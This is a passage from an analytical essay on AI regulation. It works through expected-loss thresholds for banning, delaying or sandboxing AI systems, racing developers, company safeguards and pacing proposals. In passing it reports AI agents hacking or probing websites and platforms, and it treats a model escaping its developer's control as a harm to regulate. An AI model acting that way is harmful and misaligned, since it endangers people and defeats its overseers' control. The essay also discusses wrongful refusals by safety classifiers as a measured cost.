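This counts B as lost even if the system would have proved dangerous and brought no benefits. Correcting for that gives a threshold of (q + B/L)/(1 + B/L). The two thresholds are almost the same when L is much larger than B, and the corrected one equals the usual 1/(1 + R) when q is zero.

As L grows, B/L shrinks towards zero, so the threshold falls to q and stops there.

| L divided by B | Threshold, q = 0 | Threshold, q = 0.1% | Threshold, q = 5% |
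|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.1% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 5.01% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 5.0001% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1% | 5% |

The floor exists because stopping a safe system now costs B + qL, which also grows with L. R therefore cannot exceed (1 − q)/q, which is 999 when q is 0.1% and 19 when q is 5%. A bounded loss function also limits R, but it does so by treating eight billion deaths as hardly worse than eight million.

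At q = 5% and a base rate of 1%, a regulator with the pass/fail test should stop only the systems that fail, however large L is. At q = 0.1%, one pass isn't quite enough to allow a system once L exceeds about 8,000 times B, because it leaves a 1 in 892 chance of danger. A second, independent pass lowers that chance to about 1 in 8,000, which is enough for any L. But if q were only one in a million, a safety argument that left a 1 in 100,000 chance of danger would still not be enough when L was large enough. The floor prevents a blanket prohibition only if q is higher than the lowest probability of danger that the evidence can establish.

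q includes only the risk of catastrophe that prohibition adds, because any risk that is the same whether or not AI is prohibited cancels out. If other dangers carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a safe AI system would remove a fifth of that risk, q is about 1%.

### A principle that forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about precaution in general in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all" because it requires regulation of anything that might be harmful, and regulation can create risks too. The principle therefore forbids regulating, doing nothing and everything in between. If banning AI counts as an activity, the Wingspread version of the principle would put the burden on supporters of a ban to prove that the ban is safe.

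Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume nature is benign, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities and forget the side effects of regulation. For instance, a machine takeover is easier to picture than a pandemic that a prohibited AI system would have stopped. But Sunstein accepts that even a small chance of disaster can justify spending money to prevent it. This criticism does not apply to the expected-loss rule as long as the regulator estimates q as well as p.

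Pascal's wager faces a similar objection. Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to try to believe in God. The usual reply, which Duncan explains in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, is that Pascal considered only the Christian God. If some other god might reward unbelievers, disbelief also has an infinite expected reward. Duncan disputes the more ambitious version of this reply. According to the study notes *Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Manson raised the same objection to precautionary arguments that appeal to catastrophe, because the remedy might also cause a catastrophe.

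Defenders of the wager can answer that the gods are not equally likely, and defenders of precaution can say the same about the two catastrophes. Standard expected value can't use this answer when losses are infinite. *Taking stock of infinite value* (Bartha, 2007) avoids the problem by measuring outcomes against each other as ratios, called relative utilities. Suppose no benefit of AI, however large, is worth any chance of extinction. Losing the benefits then counts as zero relative to extinction, but a 5% chance of extinction is still fifty times as bad as a 0.1% chance. In the threshold formula, this sets B/L to zero and leaves p and q as ordinary numbers, so the threshold is exactly q. *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital* (DesRoches, 2020) uses the same approach to give priority to the parts of the environment that people need to survive.

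Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* describes and criticises a simpler rule that Bartha and DesRoches later proposed. This is the rule discussed earlier, which chooses the option with the lower probability of catastrophe and uses other losses only to break ties. They argue that it avoids the paralysis Sunstein described. If going ahead with AI carries a 3% risk of catastrophe and banning it carries 0.5%, the rule favours the ban, and with the figures reversed it favours going ahead.

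Stefánsson objects that too much depends, under the rule, on where catastrophe begins. Suppose a government counts a certain number of intensive-care patients as catastrophic, and all its trusted experts expect a pandemic without a lockdown to stay one patient below that number. If an unreliable expert predicts one more patient, no economic benefit could justify avoiding the lockdown. The problem is less serious for extinction, which either happens or doesn't, but losing control of AI could come in many degrees. Stefánsson still allows that the rule may work well in practice when nobody can estimate probabilities precisely.

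The rule also makes tiny differences between p and q decisive. If the estimates were 3.1% and 3%, it would require a ban however much good AI could do, although nobody can estimate either risk to a tenth of a percentage point. The expected-loss formula is less sensitive to such differences as long as B/L is not negligible. When q is uncertain, the formula uses its average, so a regulator who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% should use 2.55%.

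Sunstein's argument therefore doesn't show that the two risks cancel. Saying that they cancel worked for the dropped pencil, where nobody had evidence on either side. With AI, researchers have surveyed hundreds of experts about the danger, and supporters of a ban can fairly ask for comparable evidence that a ban is dangerous, although the lack of such evidence doesn't show that q is small.

### How a ban on AI might go wrong

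Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He gives no probabilities for them, and accepts that even a failed campaign might help by attracting money to safety research. The list is more useful for identifying what q would depend on than for estimating it.

A ban on AI might allow some other catastrophe that AI would have prevented. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with goals like ours could help avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, and he expects the risks from other technologies to grow. Suppose these risks amount to a 2% chance of extinction per century, and safe AI would halve that chance. Then q is about 1% for a ban that lasts a century but only 0.01% for a one-year delay. Adding 0.01% to the earlier threshold of 1 in 68,000 for a $1.2 trillion delay raises it to about 1 in 8,700.

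AI could also make those other dangers worse. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons or provoke a major war, and sees this as a reason to keep any pause at that stage short. Someone who doubts that safe superintelligence will follow could use the same warning to argue for stopping earlier. The protective benefit is plausible, but it depends on AI reducing more risk than it creates.

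The ban might also fail to stop everyone. Bostrom worries that work could go underground, move to less careful developers or uncooperative countries, or continue in military projects exempt from the ban, with less outside scrutiny. Let e be the chance that somebody evades the ban, and suppose their system is k times as likely to be dangerous as the one the regulator stopped. Then q = ekp, and prohibition is right only if

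p × (1 − ek) > B/L.

| Chance of evasion | Danger of the evader's system | Prohibit if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | B/L |
| 50% | the same | 2 × B/L |
| 50% | 1.5 times as high | 4 × B/L |
| 50% | at least twice as high | no value of p is enough |
| 100% | the same | no value of p is enough |

With evasion, q rises and falls with p, so the threshold has no fixed floor. If ek is below 1, a ban reduces the danger despite evasion, and the threshold still falls to zero as L grows. If ek is above 1, the ban increases the danger, and a larger L strengthens the case against it.

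The evidence about k is poor. Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified competing in AI partly by saying their own company would be safer or more responsible than its rivals. These claims can't all be true, so a developer's argument that a ban would hand AI to more dangerous people deserves some suspicion. That argument is more convincing if a ban binds only countries with strong safety rules.

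A third danger comes from enforcing the ban. Bostrom fears that the necessary controls could push the world towards totalitarianism, especially under a tightly enforced international agreement. A permanent tyranny might be less bad than extinction, in which case it should count for less in q. If a ban had a 1% chance of causing such a tyranny, and the tyranny were a tenth as bad as extinction, this risk would add 0.1 percentage points to q. But powerful AI could also help somebody seize power, so the regulator has to subtract whatever risk of tyranny the ban removes.

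Finally, a temporary ban could become permanent if people decide to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This risk raises B even if q stays the same. Suppose q is zero and the $1.2 trillion delay has a 10% chance of turning into the permanent ban that would forgo $1,000 trillion. The expected cost of the delay is then about $101 trillion, and the threshold rises from 1 in 68,000 to about 1 in 800.

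### The case for a worldwide ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Bostrom, they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom because they are extremely pessimistic that anyone could give it suitable goals. The treaty they propose would have no end date and would also cover the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest creating genetically enhanced researchers to help build it safely.

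Their argument holds even if L isn't enormous. If p is 95% and q is 50%, prohibition is still right if B is less than 45% of L. Most of the possible harms on Bostrom's list would change that only if they were nearly certain and nearly as bad as extinction. Anyone who accepts a p of 95% should therefore support even a risky ban, unless they think evaders would build the same system anyway or they value the forgone health benefits as highly as Bostrom does. Someone who puts p at 1% has much more reason to care whether q is 0.1% or 5%.

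The treaty's breadth also addresses one of Bostrom's objections. If a pause stopped only the training of new systems, hardware and algorithms would keep improving, and AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Banning the infrastructure and research as well would limit those improvements and make evasion harder. But it would require more intrusive enforcement, which increases the risk of concentrated power. A regulator who assumes that few would evade a worldwide ban must therefore also count the risks of the strict enforcement it would need.

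### Why a larger loss may not stop a race

A regulator chooses between allowing AI and stopping it, but a developer in a race chooses between deploying first and letting a rival do so. In Tan's race between two identical developers, the winner gets nearly everything, and a developer who waits expects the other to deploy. Let V be the value of a safe system, I the cost of deploying it, D each developer's loss in a catastrophe and S the share of V that goes to the loser. The expected payoffs are

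deploying first: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I

coming second: S(1 − p)V − pD.

The shared loss, pD, cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever

V > I/[(1 − 2S)(1 − p)].

Suppose V is 100, I is 5, p is 20%, D is 1,000 and the loser gets nothing. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −125, and coming second has one of −200. If neither developer deployed, each would get 0 and be better off, but each prefers going first to coming second. If D rises to a million, the payoffs become −199,925 and −200,000, and the advantage of going first is still 75.

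Tan calls the range in which developers deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In the example, it covers every V between 6.25 and about 256. A larger D raises only the upper end, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If a developer also thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D strengthens its incentive to go first. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% for its own system and 20% for its rival's, the difference adds a tenth of D to the advantage of going first.

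The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival will also hold back, in which case nobody deploys. The advantage of going first in the example is then 75 − 0.02D, which is negative when D exceeds 3,750. With a 1% chance of restraint, D has to exceed 37,500. A large enough shared loss can therefore deter a developer who sees any fixed chance that waiting will prevent deployment altogether. Tan also assumes that safety improves with time, but compares the payoffs at a single moment, which leaves out any improvement that might occur before the rival deploys.

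Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, found a more hopeful result for the period before a race begins. In their model, both sides can settle into restraint if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two models differ mainly in whether a developer's restraint can affect what its rival does. Tan argues that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise people's estimates of D. But such a disaster might also make each developer expect the other to hold back, and then D would again affect their decisions.

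For a regulator who can stop both developers, D never cancels out of the comparison. In the example, deploying has a combined expected payoff of −325, compared with 0 if neither deploys, and a larger D strengthens the case for stopping them. But if a national regulator can stop only one developer and the foreign rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system, q equals p, and a ban at home prevents nothing, however large L is.

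Tan proposes changing the payoffs of the race. In the example, the advantage of going first would disappear if the loser received about 47% of the prize, or if the first developer had to put up a deposit of 375 that it would lose if its system proved dangerous. The deposit would have to be twice D to match the socially best threshold at every V, and Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much against a global catastrophe.

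## Does acting on a weak signal have to mean a ban?

So far, the regulator has mostly had to choose between allowing a system and stopping it. A regulator could also order more tests, delay the release or limit who may use the system. These responses remove less of the danger than a ban, but they can be so much less burdensome that they are worthwhile at far lower probabilities of catastrophe.

Suppose a response costs c, whether or not the system is dangerous, and averts a share e of the loss L from a catastrophe. At a probability of danger p, it saves p × e × L on average, so it beats doing nothing when

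p > c/(eL).

The table applies this to three responses when L is 1,000,000. The figures are only illustrative.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Beats doing nothing above | Beats the next milder response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 1 | 10% | 0.001% | – |
| Delay | 100 | 30% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Ban | 100,000 | 90% | 11% | 17% |

The last column compares the responses step by step. A ban costs 99,900 more than a delay and averts another 60% of the loss, so the extra cost is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 99,900/600,000, or about 17%. At a probability of 12%, a ban beats doing nothing by 8,000, but a delay beats doing nothing by 35,900. A regulator who considered only allowing or banning the system would therefore ban it when a delay would be much better.

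With all three responses available, the regulator should do nothing when the probability of danger is below 0.001%, order tests up to 0.05%, delay the system up to 17% and ban it above that. The worked example's base rate is 1%, so the regulator should delay the system even before anybody has seen a test result.

Responses can also be combined. If the tests and the delay avert their shares independently, together they avert 37% of the loss at a cost of 101, and a ban is better than the pair only when the probability of danger is above about 19%. Some responses are never the best choice. A licensing scheme that cost 50,000 and averted 40% of the loss would be better than doing nothing above 12.5%, but either the delay or the ban would always be better than licensing.

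The hardest figure to estimate is e. A company can work out roughly what a six-month delay costs it, but nobody has measured how much of a catastrophe the delay would avert.

### A large enough loss still leads to a ban

All these thresholds shrink in proportion as L grows.

| L | Test above | Delay above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 6,000 |
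| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 6 million |

A safety argument with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed could lower the probability of danger to about 1 in 100,000. At that probability, the best response is still a delay if L = 1 billion, and a ban if L = 1 trillion. As L grows without limit, the most effective response becomes the best choice at any probability of danger above zero, regardless of its cost.

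Milder responses raise the threshold for a ban less than one might hope. With a 1 in 100,000 probability of danger, a regulator who can only allow or ban should ban once L exceeds about 11 billion. Adding the delay as an option raises that threshold only to about 17 billion. If the delay averted 80% of the loss instead of 30%, the threshold would be about 100 billion. How much a milder response raises the threshold therefore depends mainly on how close it comes to being as effective as a ban.

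If a milder response averts at least as much of the loss as a ban, the ban is never the better choice, however large L is. This could happen if many developers evaded the ban.

### A different light for each response

Kaivanto's account of red and green lights allows for a range of interventions. In his view, a regulator can judge whether precaution is justified only after specifying the precaution. The regulator first lists the possible interventions, which for AI might include limits on the countries or applications a system may spread to. The regulator then estimates the cost of each kind of error for each intervention, keeps the interventions that qualify for an immediate red light, and picks the one with the greatest net benefit to society. Combinations of interventions need their own estimates, because their costs may differ from the sum of the individual costs.

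In the example, each response has its own cost ratio, R = (eL − c)/c. At L = 1 billion, R is about 100 million for testing, 3 million for the delay and 9,000 for the ban. With the worked example's test and Kaivanto's illustrative tolerance, a red light requires an R of at least about 147,000. The regulator should therefore order the delay at once but wait for the test result before deciding on a ban. His approach sensibly allows a cheap precaution to go ahead before there is enough evidence to justify an expensive one.

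Kaivanto's regulator waits and monitors in the range between the two lights. A regulatory sandbox can keep a new product in that range by letting a company try it on a limited scale, usually for about six months, while the regulator watches what happens. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 open sandboxes around the world, in fields ranging from insurance to energy. Britain's medicines regulator started one for AI medical devices in 2024.

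A sandbox lowers R by limiting the harm from a mistake. If a diagnostic tool harms one patient in a hundred, a trial with 1,000 patients harms 10 people, while a national launch with a million patients harms 10,000. The regulator also learns from the trial how often the tool fails and how serious its failures are.

Kaivanto thinks this works for particular applications of AI but not for the general-purpose models behind them. Such a model has an open-ended range of uses, careless and criminal users will find more, and copies can run on local computers and cross borders easily. The regulator therefore can't list the possible errors or determine how bad each would be, so it can't calculate R or keep it within the right range.

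Kaivanto applies this objection only to limited trials, but a regulator who can't estimate the costs of a limited trial can't estimate the costs of a full release or a ban either. The same lack of estimates would also rule out his red and green lights for these models.

A sandbox limits the loss only if the system stays inside it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) mentions a series of incidents, disclosed by leading AI companies that summer, in which AI agents hacked or probed websites and platforms. Restricting a model to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, protects well against malicious users but less well against a system that causes harm by itself.

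### What waiting is worth

Delay can also be worthwhile because it gives the regulator time to learn. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and that the loss would be 5,000 from a catastrophe, 100 from a needless permanent ban, and 1 from a year's wait. The earlier pass/fail test, which is right 90% of the time, will be ready in a year.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Allow the system now | 50 |
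| Ban it now | 99 |
| Wait a year, then follow the test | 15.9 |

The last figure is the sum of 1 for the wait, 5 for dangerous systems that pass and 9.9 for safe ones that fail. On today's evidence, allowing the system is better than banning it, but waiting is better than either. Waiting would still be better if the loss from the wait itself were as high as 35.

As Kaivanto recounts, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of value in 1974, using the development of wilderness as their example. People can't restore a forest once they have built on it, so preserving it keeps both options open. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, the chance to use that knowledge is a reason to preserve it for now.

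Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) studied a wider class of decisions, in which today's actions permanently increase tomorrow's risks. They found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early measures, because people can relax them as they learn more. But where the harm builds up through consumption, as with pollution, this result needs further assumptions, including that people's prudence (how much an uncertain future makes them save) is at least twice their aversion to risk.

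For the utility functions in Jones's models, that condition holds only if γ is 1 or less, and Jones usually uses 2. When γ is above 1, the prospect of learning can justify less caution today, because people who know more later can handle the damage better. So uncertainty is a reasonable argument for being strict about AI now, but it doesn't prove that strictness is right for every value of γ.

The wilderness example also makes the case for waiting look more one-sided than it is. People who die while a useful AI system waits for approval are a permanent loss too, which is why the launch dates Bostrom finds best are often only months or a few years away.

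Waiting for the test result also has no value when the stakes are so high that the regulator should ban the system even if it passes. In the example, this happens once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 89,100.

### Safeguards against a danger nobody has confirmed

AI companies already respond to weak signs of danger with measures milder than a ban. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, so the company "could not rule out the need" for these safeguards. Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards.

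The main new safeguard for Opus 4 was a set of language models that read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations and remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

Under Anthropic's policy, the stricter safeguards applied if a model reached the danger threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the safeguards are unnecessary. But Anthropic both pays for the safeguards and judges whether it has met that burden.

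OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online. OpenAI treated the system as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that dangerous abilities were getting harder to rule out, which suggests that such precautions will cover more and more models.

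These safeguards also refuse some harmless requests. When Anthropic's researchers tried an earlier version on ordinary traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic concedes that some wrongful refusals are inevitable but says it reduced them significantly before launch.

The formula can roughly estimate when such safeguards are worthwhile. Suppose people send a billion harmless requests a day, the safeguards wrongly refuse 0.38% of them, and each refusal costs a dollar. The refusals then cost about $1.4 billion a year. If each life is valued at $10 million and the safeguards avert half the loss from an attack that would kill a million people, they are worth having when the yearly chance of such an attack is above 1 in 3,600. For an attack that would kill 1,000 people, the threshold is 28%. On these assumptions, Anthropic was right to start with biological weapons, which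 could kill on the larger scale.

### Deciding the limit in advance

The phrase "could not rule out" doesn't specify how much risk would be too much. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wants companies to state a limit. Its *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the probability of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A company that has published its limit can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it has a new reason to produce a low estimate.

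The proposal doesn't include a figure for AI, and the limits used in other industries differ widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a chance of one in a million per year. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow only one in 100 billion. If the benefits at stake were similar, the Swiss rules would imply an R 100,000 times as high. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so the limits may be poor evidence of how anyone weighed missed catastrophes against false alarms.

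Many industries use two limits with a graded response between them. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. In between, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

The rule for this middle range is similar to the formula for graded responses, but stricter. If "grossly" means tenfold, an operator must adopt a safety measure once the probability reaches a tenth of c/(eL). An AI regulator could use the same structure, with a ban above the upper limit and tests, safeguards or short delays below it.

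Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for such decisions. Under the proposal, companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds, such as how much weapons advice a model can give, and would use their risk limits to help set them. If a system's estimated risk exceeded a limit, the company might have to run more tests or tell its board or the regulator. The company would have to produce the estimate, and the regulator would have to check it.

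This is a modest use of a threshold, and a determined company could find reasons to override it. But a regulator can challenge a published number more easily than an unstated one.

### Slow down or stop?

A public statement from October 2025 is much more demanding because it puts the burden of proof on developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

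The statement gives no probability and leaves scientists to decide how small the risk has to be. The first condition is clearly not met, because the median researcher in Grace's survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. But the condition could be met one day, unlike a demand for proof that no harm can occur, because scientists can agree that something is safe while a small risk remains. The prohibition also covers only superintelligence, so a regulator could support it and still approve most AI systems.

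Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours slowing down AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that not building AI deprives people of its benefits and that building it too fast is reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a law that would include a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors.

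Under this proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) says this wait could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

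The wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, whatever its tests show, so the probability of danger needed to trigger it is effectively zero. That is reasonable for a response with small enough downsides. Nobody has to prove danger to start the wait. Once it ends, the company can go ahead unless some other rule prevents it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a longer stop.

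In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk.

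A short delay could still be worth its cost. If a year's delay costs $1.2 trillion, 126 days cost about $410 billion. If we value the lives of everyone now alive at $82,000 trillion, a delay that averted only 1% of the risk would be worthwhile as long as the risk of extinction was above about 1 in 2,000. That delay would leave 99% of the risk in place, so the calculation doesn't show that a short delay is enough.

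Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is nowhere near enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view the driver needs to stop, whereas Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50 km/h and the 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so slowing down helps if the driver can see the edge in time and is willing to brake. If slowing down averts none of the risk, then e is zero and even a tiny delay is wasted. For AI, whether it helps depends on what evaluators can find out during the wait and whether anybody will act on it.

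The choice also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who puts the risk at 50% has much less reason to settle for a few months.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers adjusting the speed of AI development to halting it, because development might have to resume from a worse position after a halt. But he objects that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so its supporters can claim benefits that no actual policy would bring. A fixed waiting period at least gives critics something definite to measure.

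### When the government has to prove the danger

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that puts the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

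Independent evaluators would examine the models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The bill is weaker in this respect than the FRONTIER Act, already before the House of Representatives, which would let the government stop risky models and set standards for evaluators.

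The draft doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. If judges took "imminent risk" to mean that harm was more likely than not, the threshold would be 50%, which implies that a missed catastrophe is no worse than a needless block (R = 1). If a 1% chance was enough, R would be 99. Much of the bill's effect would depend on how judges interpreted the phrase.

A good reason to involve a court is that a judge would make it harder for officials to stop a safe system on a whim. According to Bot Mutiny, export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models in the summer of 2026 after a hurried series of phone calls between officials and the company. The bill also requires safety frameworks, evaluations and incident reports without any proof of danger, so it reserves its highest standard for its most drastic response.

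But the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That is like counting c in the formula and leaving out eL, although the judge would already have found a risk of serious harm.

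The bill also uses the same standard of proof for 51 deaths as for eight billion. A rule that weighed errors by the harm they cause would let the government act on far weaker evidence when eight billion lives are at risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates think the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic has said it will revise the part that overrides state laws.

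Revising that part would still leave the draft without a middle option. No federal department could suspend a model on its own authority, so even a two-week delay would need a judge's order and proof of imminent danger. In the illustrative example, a delay was worthwhile at about 1/300 of the probability needed to justify a ban.
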